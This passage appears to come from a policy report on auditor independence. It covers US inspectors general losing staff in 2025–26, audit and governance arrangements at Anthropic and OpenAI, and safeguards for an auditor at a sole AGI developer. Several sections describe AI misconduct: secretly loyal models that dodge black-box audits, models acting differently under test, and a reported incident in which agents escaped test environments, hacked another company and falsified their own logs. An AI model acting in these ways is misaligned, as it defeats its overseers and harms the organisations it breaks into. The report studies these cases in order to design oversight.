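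Pasternak reports a smaller drop, about 12% between 2024 and early 2026. He counts the combined staff of all the offices at an earlier date, while the Partnership appears to average the percentages for each department. The Treasury's office lost 68 people, or 30%, and the Defense Department's lost 258, or 14%. Averaging the percentages gives the two offices equal weight, although the Defense office is about ten times as large.

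### Fewer audits and investigations

The Partnership for Public Service has made the most systematic attempt to measure these offices' output. Using the offices' twice-yearly reports to Congress, it counted the audits and investigative reports that offices in cabinet departments issued between October 2025 and March 2026, then compared the counts with the average for 2020 to 2024. It published the results in July 2026 and revised them in August, partly because of a dispute about how to count the veterans' affairs audits.

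The average office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than before. Eleven departments' offices issued fewer audits and two issued more. The Education Department's office issued 66% fewer audits, when large staff cuts had raised doubts about whether the department could still monitor its own programs.

The three offices that lost the largest shares of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports:

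| Department | Change in staff | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| HUD | −25% | −59% |

Investigations fell about twice as much as staff. A simple explanation is that the law requires some audits, such as the yearly check of an agency's accounts, while most investigations are optional. Suppose an office has 100 employees and needs 60 of them for required work. If 25 leave, the number available for everything else drops from 40 to 15, a fall of 63%. A modest staff cut can therefore remove most of an office's capacity to choose what it investigates, including matters management would rather it left alone.

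The figures can't show that Trump's dismissal of the inspectors general caused the whole decline. A 43-day government shutdown fell entirely within the six months that the Partnership studied and took up nearly 24% of that period. If an office stopped work for the whole shutdown, its output might have fallen by more than audits did on average, and by about as much as investigations did. Many offices probably kept some people working, which would have made the real effect smaller. The August revision allowed for shutdowns when it examined how late the twice-yearly reports were, but apparently not when it counted audits.

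The lateness figures suggest that shutdowns matter. Reports on the six months to September 2025, which offices had to prepare during the shutdown, took 106 days to become public, twice the usual 53. For the next period, the delays mostly returned to normal. (The Homeland Security report was still missing in mid-August, but that department had been through three funding lapses.)

The effects of the staff cuts are also hard to separate from those of the dismissals, because the administration was shrinking almost the whole government at the same time. Trump dismissed 11 of 13 cabinet inspectors general, and the two he kept, one of whom was Cuffari, are too few for a comparison. The Treasury's office offers weak evidence that losing staff does a great deal of damage by itself. Its inspector general post was already vacant in January 2025, yet its investigative reports fell as steeply as those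 of the other two offices in the table.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The years from 2020 to 2024 included the pandemic, when emergency spending gave auditors an unusually large amount to check. An audit can take more than a year, so some of the reports published in late 2025 must have come from audits begun under the dismissed inspectors general. The analysts also counted reports without judging them, so a review of one clinic counts as much as a review of a national program. They see little reason to think that the offices have switched to fewer, more ambitious audits. They are probably right, since an office that has lost a fifth of its staff is more likely to choose less ambitious ones.

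Less auditing took place, and the loss of staff is the most likely single cause. The dismissals' contribution is unknown. If they mainly made auditors more cautious, a count of reports would miss most of that effect, because it doesn't measure how cautious each report is.

### When the websites went dark

Small audit offices often share services they could not afford alone. The council of inspectors general trains auditors, runs a public library of more than 34,000 reports and hosts the websites of 28 offices, including their links for reporting fraud and abuse.

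On 1 October 2025 the library and at least 15 of those websites went offline because the White House budget office had refused to release the council's money. The government shutdown that began the same day was not the cause, since the council gets most of its money from its member offices through a fund that does not expire at the end of the year, as Defense One's *Trump administration knocks out at least 15 oversight websites* (2025) explains. The budget office's spokesperson said that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan" and "in some cases, have lied to the public."

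Two Republican committee chairs had tried to prevent this. Collins and Grassley (2025) wrote to the budget office on 29 September that Congress had already approved the money. Budget staff had told them that the decision might be part of a review of the council, and the senators asked why the council could not stay open during a review.

The websites that went offline included that of the veterans' affairs inspector general, whose hotline receives 30,000 to 40,000 contacts a year, according to POGO's *The Administration’s Latest Attack on Oversight*. Some offices posted phone numbers and substitute forms on social media, but a nervous employee who found a broken link might not have kept looking. Government Executive (2025) reported that at least four offices were still completely offline later in October.

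In November, after pressure from Republican senators, the budget office released nearly $4.3 million to keep the council running until 30 January (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it*, 2025). Without dismissing an inspector general or cutting any office's own budget, the White House had closed the channels through which many offices received complaints and published their findings.

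In July 2026 a House committee approved a bill to abolish the council. Supporters cited GAO's finding that the council often broke its own rules when it investigated inspectors general, according to *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026). The complaint is fair, but the bill would give the council's work to the White House budget office, which had just cut off the council's funding. Under an amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the budget director would also mediate disputes that inspectors general submit about matters involving more than one of them.

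By late September the House had not scheduled a vote, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. But the council may have become less willing to protest. Within hours of the January 2025 dismissals, its chair at the time told the White House that they looked unlawful. Its members elected Mason chair in March 2026.

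An AGI developer's auditor would face the same danger if its complaints line ran on the developer's servers. Running the line and the website outside the company would cost very little.

### Safeguards already in the law

The Congressional Research Service describes several ways Congress has protected the capacity of these offices. One is to give the inspectors general of large agencies their own budget accounts, so an agency head cannot quietly move their money to something else. Inspectors general of smaller agencies share the agency's account, which makes their money easier to divert.

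The president's budget must also show how much each inspector general originally requested. If the president proposes so little that it would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, the inspector general can say so in the same document. The Transportation Department's office did this in response to a proposed 13% cut for 2027. Such a warning helps a legislature that wants to protect its auditors, and Congress has maintained funding on average. But neither the separate account nor the warning requires anyone to spend the money on auditors, which is how staff could fall by a fifth without a budget cut. Protecting an office's capacity would also require protecting its hiring, for example by letting it fill vacancies during a general hiring freeze.

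When the inspector general of a large agency leaves, a deputy takes over automatically. The inspector general can name this person in writing beforehand; otherwise, the principal deputy takes over. This keeps the office running from the first day and stops management from choosing the replacement by default.

The president can override the succession, but since 2022 only with somebody who worked in an inspector general's office for at least 90 of the 365 days before the post fell vacant. A political appointee whom the White House places in an audit office in January could qualify by April. A requirement of several years would be much harder to get around, and many career deputies could easily meet it.

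## Audit arrangements at AI developers today

Schuett concluded from public documents that none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit unit in 2024, though he allowed that some might have had one under another name. He thought they all needed such a unit.

### Schuett's argument

Schuett gives several reasons for internal audit besides the unpredictability of dangerous abilities. Once a model is on the market, its developer cannot reliably prevent it from doing harm, and the model may spread further through theft or imitation. The methods for assessing these risks are so new that some are probably faulty, so it makes sense to employ people to find out which ones. Developers also seemed to skip risk management practices that are routine in other industries.

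In the Three Lines Model, internal auditors are separate from both the engineers and the risk specialists. The chief risk officer might tell the directors that a new model cannot help an amateur make a virus. The chief audit executive would tell them how far to trust that statement, and might advise against relying on it much if the engineers who built the model had also tested it.

Schuett gives four reasons why a developer's tests may mislead it. The developer may not have tested for some ability, or the results may not hold outside the laboratory. Staff who want to release a model may play down a bad result. A model might behave well only because it can detect that it is being tested. Auditors could do a lot to reduce missing tests and wishful interpretation by asking how the company chose its tests and attending the meetings that discuss the results. To catch a deceptive model, they would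 have to run their own experiments.

Internal auditors could also check whether the developer keeps its promises. When Schuett wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks that committed them to pause if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate.

Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in OpenAI's methods. He argues that such delays can benefit the developer. His example is Google, whose parent company lost $100 billion in market value after the chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. The example is weak because auditors who review risk management would not normally check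 a chatbot's facts.

Because management can capture internal auditors, he recommends using external auditors, independent testers and ethics boards as well. Hardly anyone knows both AI and auditing, so developers would have to teach auditors about AI or AI specialists about auditing, and he suggests doing some of each. He does not say exactly how a developer should set up the unit.

### What the auditors would examine

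In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of models, systems and governance.

A model audit checks whether the model behaves as the developer believes, for example whether its filters still block harmful requests when someone tries hard to get around them. A systems audit examines the controls around the model, including who can copy it and whether anyone would notice a theft. A governance audit looks at who decides to release a model, what they know when they decide, and whether they follow the company's rules.

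Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, can delay a release, and go out of date when people find new ways around the safeguards. System auditors can draw on decades of practice in computer security. They can find out whether staff would notice an attack on the safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but may miss what happens in practice. In 2017, for example, hackers broke into Equifax, an American credit agency, through a vulnerability the company knew about but had failed to fix, despite its written policies for handling security risks.

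Gomez and colleagues also rate governance audits as causing the least friction. That is probably true for the engineers, but these audits may be the riskiest for the auditor, because a bad finding may concern the chief executive rather than the kind of technical fault a model audit might find, such as a faulty filter.

### Who would do the work, and how often

A developer could employ all its auditors, pay an outside firm to do everything, or employ a head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the company and can examine secret material without taking it off the premises, but the public may not believe them. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it has to learn how the company works and needs access to its secrets. Gomez and colleagues think the mixed arrangement offers the best balance, provided it is clear who is responsible for what. A company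 can also change its arrangement over time. Monzo, a British online bank, relied entirely on an outside firm in 2018 and had a largely in-house team by 2024.

Anthropic has tried something like the mixed arrangement. When it assessed the risk that its models might sabotage its work, an internal team and METR both reviewed the assessment. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence itself. This protected Anthropic's secrets but made the review depend on Anthropic answering honestly.

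An outside firm may be no safer from retaliation than an employee, because a developer that dislikes the firm's findings can let its contract run out. The firm has even more to lose if it also hopes to sell the developer consulting or software.

Auditors in most industries examine high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. That is slow for an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues put the time between major model releases at about 110 days, so a developer might release three models between yearly audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better but would take a lot of time from the safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. A quick review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, or up to half the time between releases.

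Software can continuously monitor some controls, such as file-access records, but someone then has to audit the software. The paper recommends auditing governance yearly, auditing whatever changes fastest more often, and monitoring continuously where most of the work can be automated.

### How much the auditors may see

Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need. At an AI developer this could include the model itself, which a thief could do great harm with. Gomez and colleagues therefore consider four kinds of information separately:

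| Information | Examples | What auditors cannot judge without it | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organization charts, board minutes, policies | Who is responsible for what | Low |
| Procedural | System documentation, test methods | Whether the controls have a sound design | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedures | Medium to high |
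| Technical | The model, its logs, test results | Whether the model and the technical controls behave as the developer believes | Highest |

Suppose a developer requires two managers to approve any copying of a model. Auditors can confirm from the board minutes that this policy exists, and learn from the documentation how the approval software works. In an interview, an engineer admits that one manager lets colleagues use her password. But the auditors need the logs to find out how often this happened.

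Auditors who do not get enough access should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check. Developers can also give auditors restricted access to sensitive information. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined the private reasoning of two OpenAI models under limits on how much it could look at and for how long.

Security is a good reason to restrict auditors' access, but a developer could also easily use it as an excuse. If a developer let its head of security decide what the auditors of its security may see, it would repeat the mistake in the national security exception for US inspectors general.

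### Auditing the accounts and auditing safety

A company can have excellent auditors and still not audit its safety controls. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026, so the audit committee rules in section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now apply to it. But the outside accountants the committee hires check the company's revenue, costs and debts. They would not normally check whether a model had passed its biological weapons test.

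Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, excuses "controlled companies" from some of its governance rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The exemption does not cover the audit committee.

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have had to follow the same law on audit committees for years. Founders have long held most of the votes at both companies, so they could choose the members of each committee.

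AI developers pay for some safety checks, mostly computer security certifications and outside tests of particular models. But in December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' governance and organizational controls, or about whether they complied with their own safety frameworks.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, the committee's members in late October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission, chose both as directors.

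Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, says that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. This protects against a founder who wants to replace a committee during an investigation, because the founders cannot vote out Narasimhan or Liddell by themselves. They might be able to with employees' help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the two groups together can overrule the trust.

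Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. They serve one-year terms and elect future trustees themselves, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). One year is very short, but a trustee who wants another term needs the other trustees' votes, not the chief executive's approval. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone else can remove a trustee.

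The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." It also depends on their expertise. The trustees who joined in 2026 include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Both would need expert help to judge whether a safety test was too easy. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

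Shortly before the share sale, the trust did not even have a majority on the board. In early October, according to loops, it had filled three of its four seats on a board of seven. The six directors in office could have split evenly, leaving the chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the deciding vote. The trust could have fixed this just by filling its empty seat.

The trust also has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the chief executive dismissed an auditor who had discovered a faked safety test, the trust could not reinstate the auditor. It could replace the directors it had elected and hope that the new ones would do so, but that would be drastic and probably slow.

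In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, let staff report violations anonymously to a Responsible Scaling Officer. This was closer to the work of a compliance department than to internal audit. The policy's 2026 text also commits the company to publishing Risk Reports, with some sensitive details removed, and sets an aim of having credible outsiders review them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a power over these outside reviews that could be useful in practice. Since April 2026, it has been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

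Anthropic's management no longer has sole control over the choice of reviewer, although it still proposes the names. But the trust's power over the choice comes from a company policy that Anthropic revises often, and a later version could remove it.

Anthropic's Risk Reports explain why the company decided to continue developing and releasing its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the board and the trust must both approve the decision if it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic adds to what already exists. A company with several rivals can argue that its model adds little risk because theirs are just as dangerous. A sole AGI developer could not make that argument, so its auditors would not have to assess it.

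Anthropic also reviews its own progress toward its mission in its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, which ends with comments from the trust. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn’t expect anyone to take that on faith". She is right, since even an accurate self-assessment is not assurance.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the company's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation under the foundation's control and signed a memorandum with California's attorney general. According to Stokel-Walker, the memorandum lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the company. It also lets the committee order changes to safety procedures and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

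The committee can hold back a model, a power no inspector general has an equivalent to, and this could help protect an auditor. If OpenAI dismissed her, the committee could hold back a model until the company explained why, much as Senator Grassley held back nominees in 2020. OpenAI would have a strong financial reason to answer quickly.

The committee may not be very independent of the company, because many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has taken some precautions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. But non-profit boards usually choose their own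 members, so directors who mostly sit on both boards would probably decide whether to replace Kolter.

The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee ordinarily decides whether to release a model, after an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The committee does not make that decision, so it has to learn that something is wrong before it can step in. Part-time directors will find that difficult without auditors of their own.

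OpenAI's history also shows that a board may be unable to use a power it clearly has. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and four days later Altman was set to return. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. A later review concluded that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about safety.

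Schuett cites press reports that OpenAI's directors felt Altman had withheld important information from them. He argues from this case that directors need an independent source of information, but admits that nobody can know whether internal audit would have changed the outcome. An auditor's report might at least have given the directors evidence to show the employees. Employees of a sole AGI developer could not threaten to join a rival, but they could still refuse to work.

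### What the law asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, comes fairly close to requiring internal audit. Under commitment 8, as Gomez and colleagues summarize it, a developer must make someone responsible for assessing the adequacy of its processes for managing systemic risks, which are roughly the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The developer may decide how to organize and staff the work, however, and giving someone this responsibility does not by itself protect that person's job.

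When the code came out in July 2025, Meta declined to sign it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes commitment 8.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how the developer uses outsiders to assess those risks and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers, and tell their directors about the reports at least every quarter. This channel covers an engineer who suspects that a safety test was faked, while the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints channel might not.

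The California law also forbids retaliation against employees who assess or manage these risks, probably including safety auditors. But a dismissed auditor would first have to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, so this protection is weaker than a for-cause rule.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. As signed, neither state's law required a developer to have a head of internal audit or restricted who could dismiss one.

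### Outside evaluators inside the company

In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier AI companies and mandate risk assessments and outside testing. Mowshowitz had already concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did.

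An embedded evaluator could see the company's daily work, as an internal auditor does, but somebody else would pay her, so the chief executive could not cut her pay or deny her a promotion. After a year or two in the same building, friendship or the hope of a job at the company could still lead to capture. Her employer might also fail to act on what she found, as the OCC failed to do at Wells Fargo.

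To audit an AI developer as well as test its models, an auditor would also need a mandate that gives her access to the company's records of decisions and the right to question the people who made them.

METR, an outside organization, had deep access at OpenAI for a review it published in October 2026 of how the company monitors its own AI agents. A developer that grants such access voluntarily can decline to invite the same people back after a critical report. A law requiring the access could let someone other than the developer choose the evaluators and decide whether to remove them.

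## Protecting an audit office inside a sole AGI developer

A law could also stop the developer from deciding whether its internal auditor keeps the job. The case for doing this at a sole AGI developer has five steps:

1. The leaders of a sole AGI developer could misuse its systems or neglect their dangers.
2. People outside the developer would not find out in time.
3. An auditor inside it would.
4. The leaders would then have a reason to remove the auditor.
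5. So the leaders should not control whether the auditor stays.

Schuett has argued for some of these steps for AI developers in general. Combining them into one argument about a sole developer is an inference, and any of the steps could be wrong.

### What the leaders might do, and who would notice

Neglect is more likely than misuse, because it takes only a chief executive who thinks the safety team always exaggerates. Misuse requires someone worse, or frightened, but could do more lasting damage. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few people might use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Coups have usually needed the help of many soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. AI systems that obeyed the plotters could do those people's work. The report also warns about AI systems with secret loyalties, and about leaders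 who keep the most powerful AI for themselves.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that senior executives and technical leads are unusually well placed to give a model a secret loyalty, because they can access the training systems and get around monitoring, and because AI will take over their jobs last. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, mentions a model already in public use that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. That behavior is far less serious than a coup and may have been accidental. But the first step in the argument is only that leaders could do serious harm, which is hard to deny.

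The second step is mostly right. Apollo Research warns that a company could gain enormous economic and political power by using its AI internally, without outsiders detecting it. Gomez and colleagues found that current outside checks largely miss the risks of using models internally before release. Some evidence would still get out through resignations, leaks and electricity bills, though perhaps too late.

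*Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes making AI companies sell any model they use themselves. Outsiders could then test the same models. But a company could still keep a better model for itself, and the post says a third party would have to verify compliance. That party would probably need to work inside the company.

A sole developer would also lose the warnings that competitors give one another. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into another company's systems. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic might not have searched those records without OpenAI's disclosure.

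The same incident raises doubts about the third step. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. They had full access and still needed about two months, enough time for a fast-moving developer to get halfway to its next major release. However, the audit did explain the traffic.

An auditor who only questions the model may learn little. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted secret loyalties in small models and found that this kind of test mostly missed them, while checks of the training data found them. The third step therefore holds only if the auditor has access to the records of how the model was built and enough skilled staff to read them.

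### What the auditor should look for

The coups report suggests that an auditor looking for secret loyalties should compare the developer's public description of a model with its actual instructions and training data, and find out who approved each change. IAPS's *AI Integrity* recommends auditable records of training data, as well as logs that nobody can alter. Such logs matter because the agents at OpenAI falsified records of their own activity.

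The auditor should also keep a list of everyone who can use the strongest models without the usual safeguards. If the chief executive is on the list, the auditor should ask what the access is for.

Undeclared use of computing power is another warning sign. Suppose the developer has a million AI chips, which could run for 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Approved projects account for 670 million, and repairs and idle time for another 45 million. The missing 5 million chip-hours equal about 7,000 chips running all month. The auditor can roughly check the developer's total against its electricity bills, which come from another company.

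This check is an inference from the coups report's concern with secret projects. It would catch a large secret project, but would probably miss somebody adding a loyalty to a finished model, since that takes far less computing power than building the model did. To catch that, the auditor would need the training records.

### Would they remove the auditor?

Leaders who have neglected a danger may welcome an auditor's finding, because they can fix the problem and take the credit. Leaders who are misusing the system cannot act on the finding without giving up what they were trying to get. They have the strongest reason to remove the auditor, and the auditor's employment contract is least likely to deter them.

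The removals of inspectors general in 2020 and 2025 show that leaders sometimes dismiss auditors whose work annoys them. But someone planning misuse would do better to appoint a timid auditor from the start, so the fifth step should also cover who chooses the auditor.

Taking the decision away from the leaders still leaves open who should make it and how that person would enforce it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which deals with government agencies that use AI, calls internal audit necessary but not sufficient. It proposes that inspectors general check whether the internal auditors are doing an adequate job. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing an inside supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and "who pays the pension".

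The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it needs a sixth step, which is that someone outside the developer must be able to make the protection work. Whether anyone could depends on what kind of organization the developer is.

### A founder's company

Suppose the auditor finds the 5 million missing chip-hours and traces them to a project that the chief executive never mentioned to the board. Management can dismiss the auditor, lock the audit staff out, leave the post empty when the auditor's term ends, cut the office's funds, or change the rules that protect the office. This case and the two that follow are invented.

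The first developer is a company whose founder and chief executive holds 64% of the votes. Some years ago it signed a contract with an outside trust. Under the contract, the company may not dismiss the auditor unless an arbitrator finds cause, and the auditor keeps full access until the arbitrator decides. The company has also paid the trust two years of the audit office's budget in advance.

If the founder dismisses the auditor, the trust can ask a Delaware court to block the dismissal. This will probably work if the trustees have the courage to sue. If she has an engineer close the auditors' accounts instead, the trust can still go to court, but an order will take at least a few days, which is enough time for her to delete the project's records.

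If the auditor's term ends in four months, she could also wait and then reject every candidate to succeed him. A contract that covers only dismissal won't stop her, because she will have dismissed nobody. The contract should also let the auditor's deputy take over until both sides agree on a successor.

The money is safer, because the trust's account holds two years of budget and the founder cannot stop the auditors' pay. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed something similar for OpenAI's safety teams: separate funding that did not depend on the company's growth, board approval of appointments, and protection from removal. The founder can still refuse security passes to new recruits, so the contract needs to cover passes too.

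Suppose she needs 75% of the votes to change the charter. She has 64%, so she needs another 11 percentage points from the shareholders who hold the other 36, which might not be hard if the shares have done well. The contract with the trust would survive the change. But Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company facing an expensive halt could withdraw from such a contract, restructure, or move the work to another country. The founder could also transfer the secret project to a new company that hasn't signed the contract. The contract should therefore bind whoever receives the models and the chips, though a court would have more trouble enforcing that against a company abroad.

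### A president's project

The second developer is a US government project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out a detailed design for one. The design includes an internal audit team, possibly under a special inspector general with technical expertise, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe. A civilian board of experts would sit above both teams, and Congress would give it binding authority. The paper suggests modelling the board's appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party.

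Her audit proposals do not cover who could dismiss the special inspector general. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss both the inspector general and the board's members.

The president would therefore be able to dismiss the auditor quickly. A lockout would also succeed, as one did in 2025, although the employees who carried that one out could have refused. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders. An AI system that managed the project's accounts might lock the auditor out in seconds.

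The president would have more trouble with the board than with the inspector general. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, the project needs a supermajority of the board to agree before it may begin training a large model, continue to the next stage of training, start using the model internally or give it more access. If the law required four votes and the president had fired three of the five members, the remaining two could not approve the next step, and the project would have to stop at its next checkpoint. Leaving the inspector general's post empty would not stop the project unless Congress added that rule to the law.

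He could also reduce the audit office's staff without asking Congress to cut its budget, as his administration did elsewhere. Although he could not amend the statute himself, he could move the project to an agency that the statute did not mention. A better law would cover every federal training run above a certain size, wherever it took place.

Congress would still have its own auditor, GAO, but GAO has no authority to stop anything and would need access to a highly classified project. Forethought notes that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee the government's use of AI. The president could lose this dispute only if Congress had already written the right checkpoints into law.

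### A consortium

The third developer is an international project in which the United States holds 52% of the votes, as in MacAskill's draft treaty. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively favors an international project over the other feasible options, but raises concerns about bureaucracy and bad decisions.

If the treaty requires two-thirds of the votes to dismiss the auditor, the United States, with 52 percent, needs another 15 percent from other members. A few allies could supply that, and might well do so if the auditor was delaying a model they all wanted, much as members with different interests agreed to dismiss the Global Fund's inspector general. Also requiring most member countries to agree would make dismissal harder.

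A host government could lock the auditors out without a vote. If an American company ran the project's data centers in Virginia, the US government could quietly ask the company to keep the auditors out, and the other members could do little except complain. The other members would be in a stronger position if the auditors kept their working papers in another member country.

The auditor's post could stay empty here simply because governments could not agree on a candidate. A deputy who took over automatically would help. Funding is more vulnerable because the United States could cut the auditor's budget by itself if it counted as an ordinary decision. The treaty could instead give the office a fixed share of the project's spending. At 0.1%, a project that spent $200 billion a year would pay $200 million a year for its audits.

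Changing the treaty would usually require many governments to agree, which is the best protection of its kind among the three cases. But the United States could leave the project, and the data centers in Virginia would still be on its territory.

| Management's move | What still protects the audit office in a founder's company | In a president's project | In a consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the auditor | The trust's contract, if a court acts | Very little | A two-thirds vote, unless enough allies agree |
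| Lock the office out | Copies held by the trust | Copies held by Congress's auditor | Copies held in another member country |
| Leave the post empty | A deputy who takes over automatically | A deputy, until the president replaces him | A deputy who takes over automatically |
| Cut its funds | Money paid in advance | A separate budget, but not its staffing | A fixed share of spending |
| Change the charter | The trust's contract, unless the work moves | The statute, unless the work moves | The treaty, unless the host country leaves |

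Lockout is the most dangerous move in all three cases because one obedient administrator can carry it out, and copies of old papers do not show what happens afterward. All the copies and fallback rules in the table must exist before the dispute starts.

### Letting outsiders appoint the auditor

An outside appointing body could make it much harder for the developer's leaders to choose a timid auditor. Two proposals by Rosenbacke and colleagues could help in designing one. The first would place a supervisor inside each AI company who could stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run, and whom the company could not pay or dismiss. The second would create a small independent body to judge companies' public accounts of who controls their decisions. It would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. No contributor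 could provide more than 20% of its funding.

(Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, as they disclose, so they have some interest in the idea.)

Giving such a body the power to appoint and dismiss an auditor at a sole AGI developer is an inference from these proposals. The funding rule would need to change. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to share the cost so that none pays its own supervisor, but a sole developer has no other company to share it with. Investors could contribute, but they would probably own shares in the developer.

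An endowment would work better. An audit office with 60 staff, each costing $500,000 a year, would need $30 million a year. An endowment of $750 million earning 4% a year would cover this, at least until inflation raised the office's costs. For a company worth $1 trillion, the endowment would be less than 0.1% of its value.

The body would need a contract that a court could enforce, or a regulator that could revoke the developer's license. For a government project, the Constitution allows Congress to let a court appoint inferior officers, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A court would be a fairly good choice because judges have secure jobs. But since *Slaughter*, nobody knows whether the president could dismiss a court-appointed officer.

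An outside body could abuse its position by appointing a friend, or somebody who wanted to close the project down. It might also fail to act. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. Automatic consequences are useful partly because they don't depend on someone having the courage to order them.

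### Copies and automatic publication

Auditors can protect their evidence by regularly sending copies to a holder outside the developer. For very secret records, they could send only a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone changes the file, the code no longer matches. The outside holder would learn nothing about the file's contents but could later show that somebody had altered it. A fingerprint cannot restore a deleted file, so the auditors would still have to send full copies of their main findings.

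A stronger rule would require the auditor to deposit a monthly summary of open findings with an outside holder, such as a court or a national audit office. If management dismissed the auditor or locked the office out of the developer's systems, the holder would remove dangerous technical details and publish the rest within a week. This proposal extrapolates from the rule that US inspectors general must publish their reports within three days.

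The holder would enforce the rule by publishing, and the developer would have to persuade a judge to stop publication. Dismissing the auditor would also no longer hide a finding, although a leader who only wanted revenge might do it anyway.

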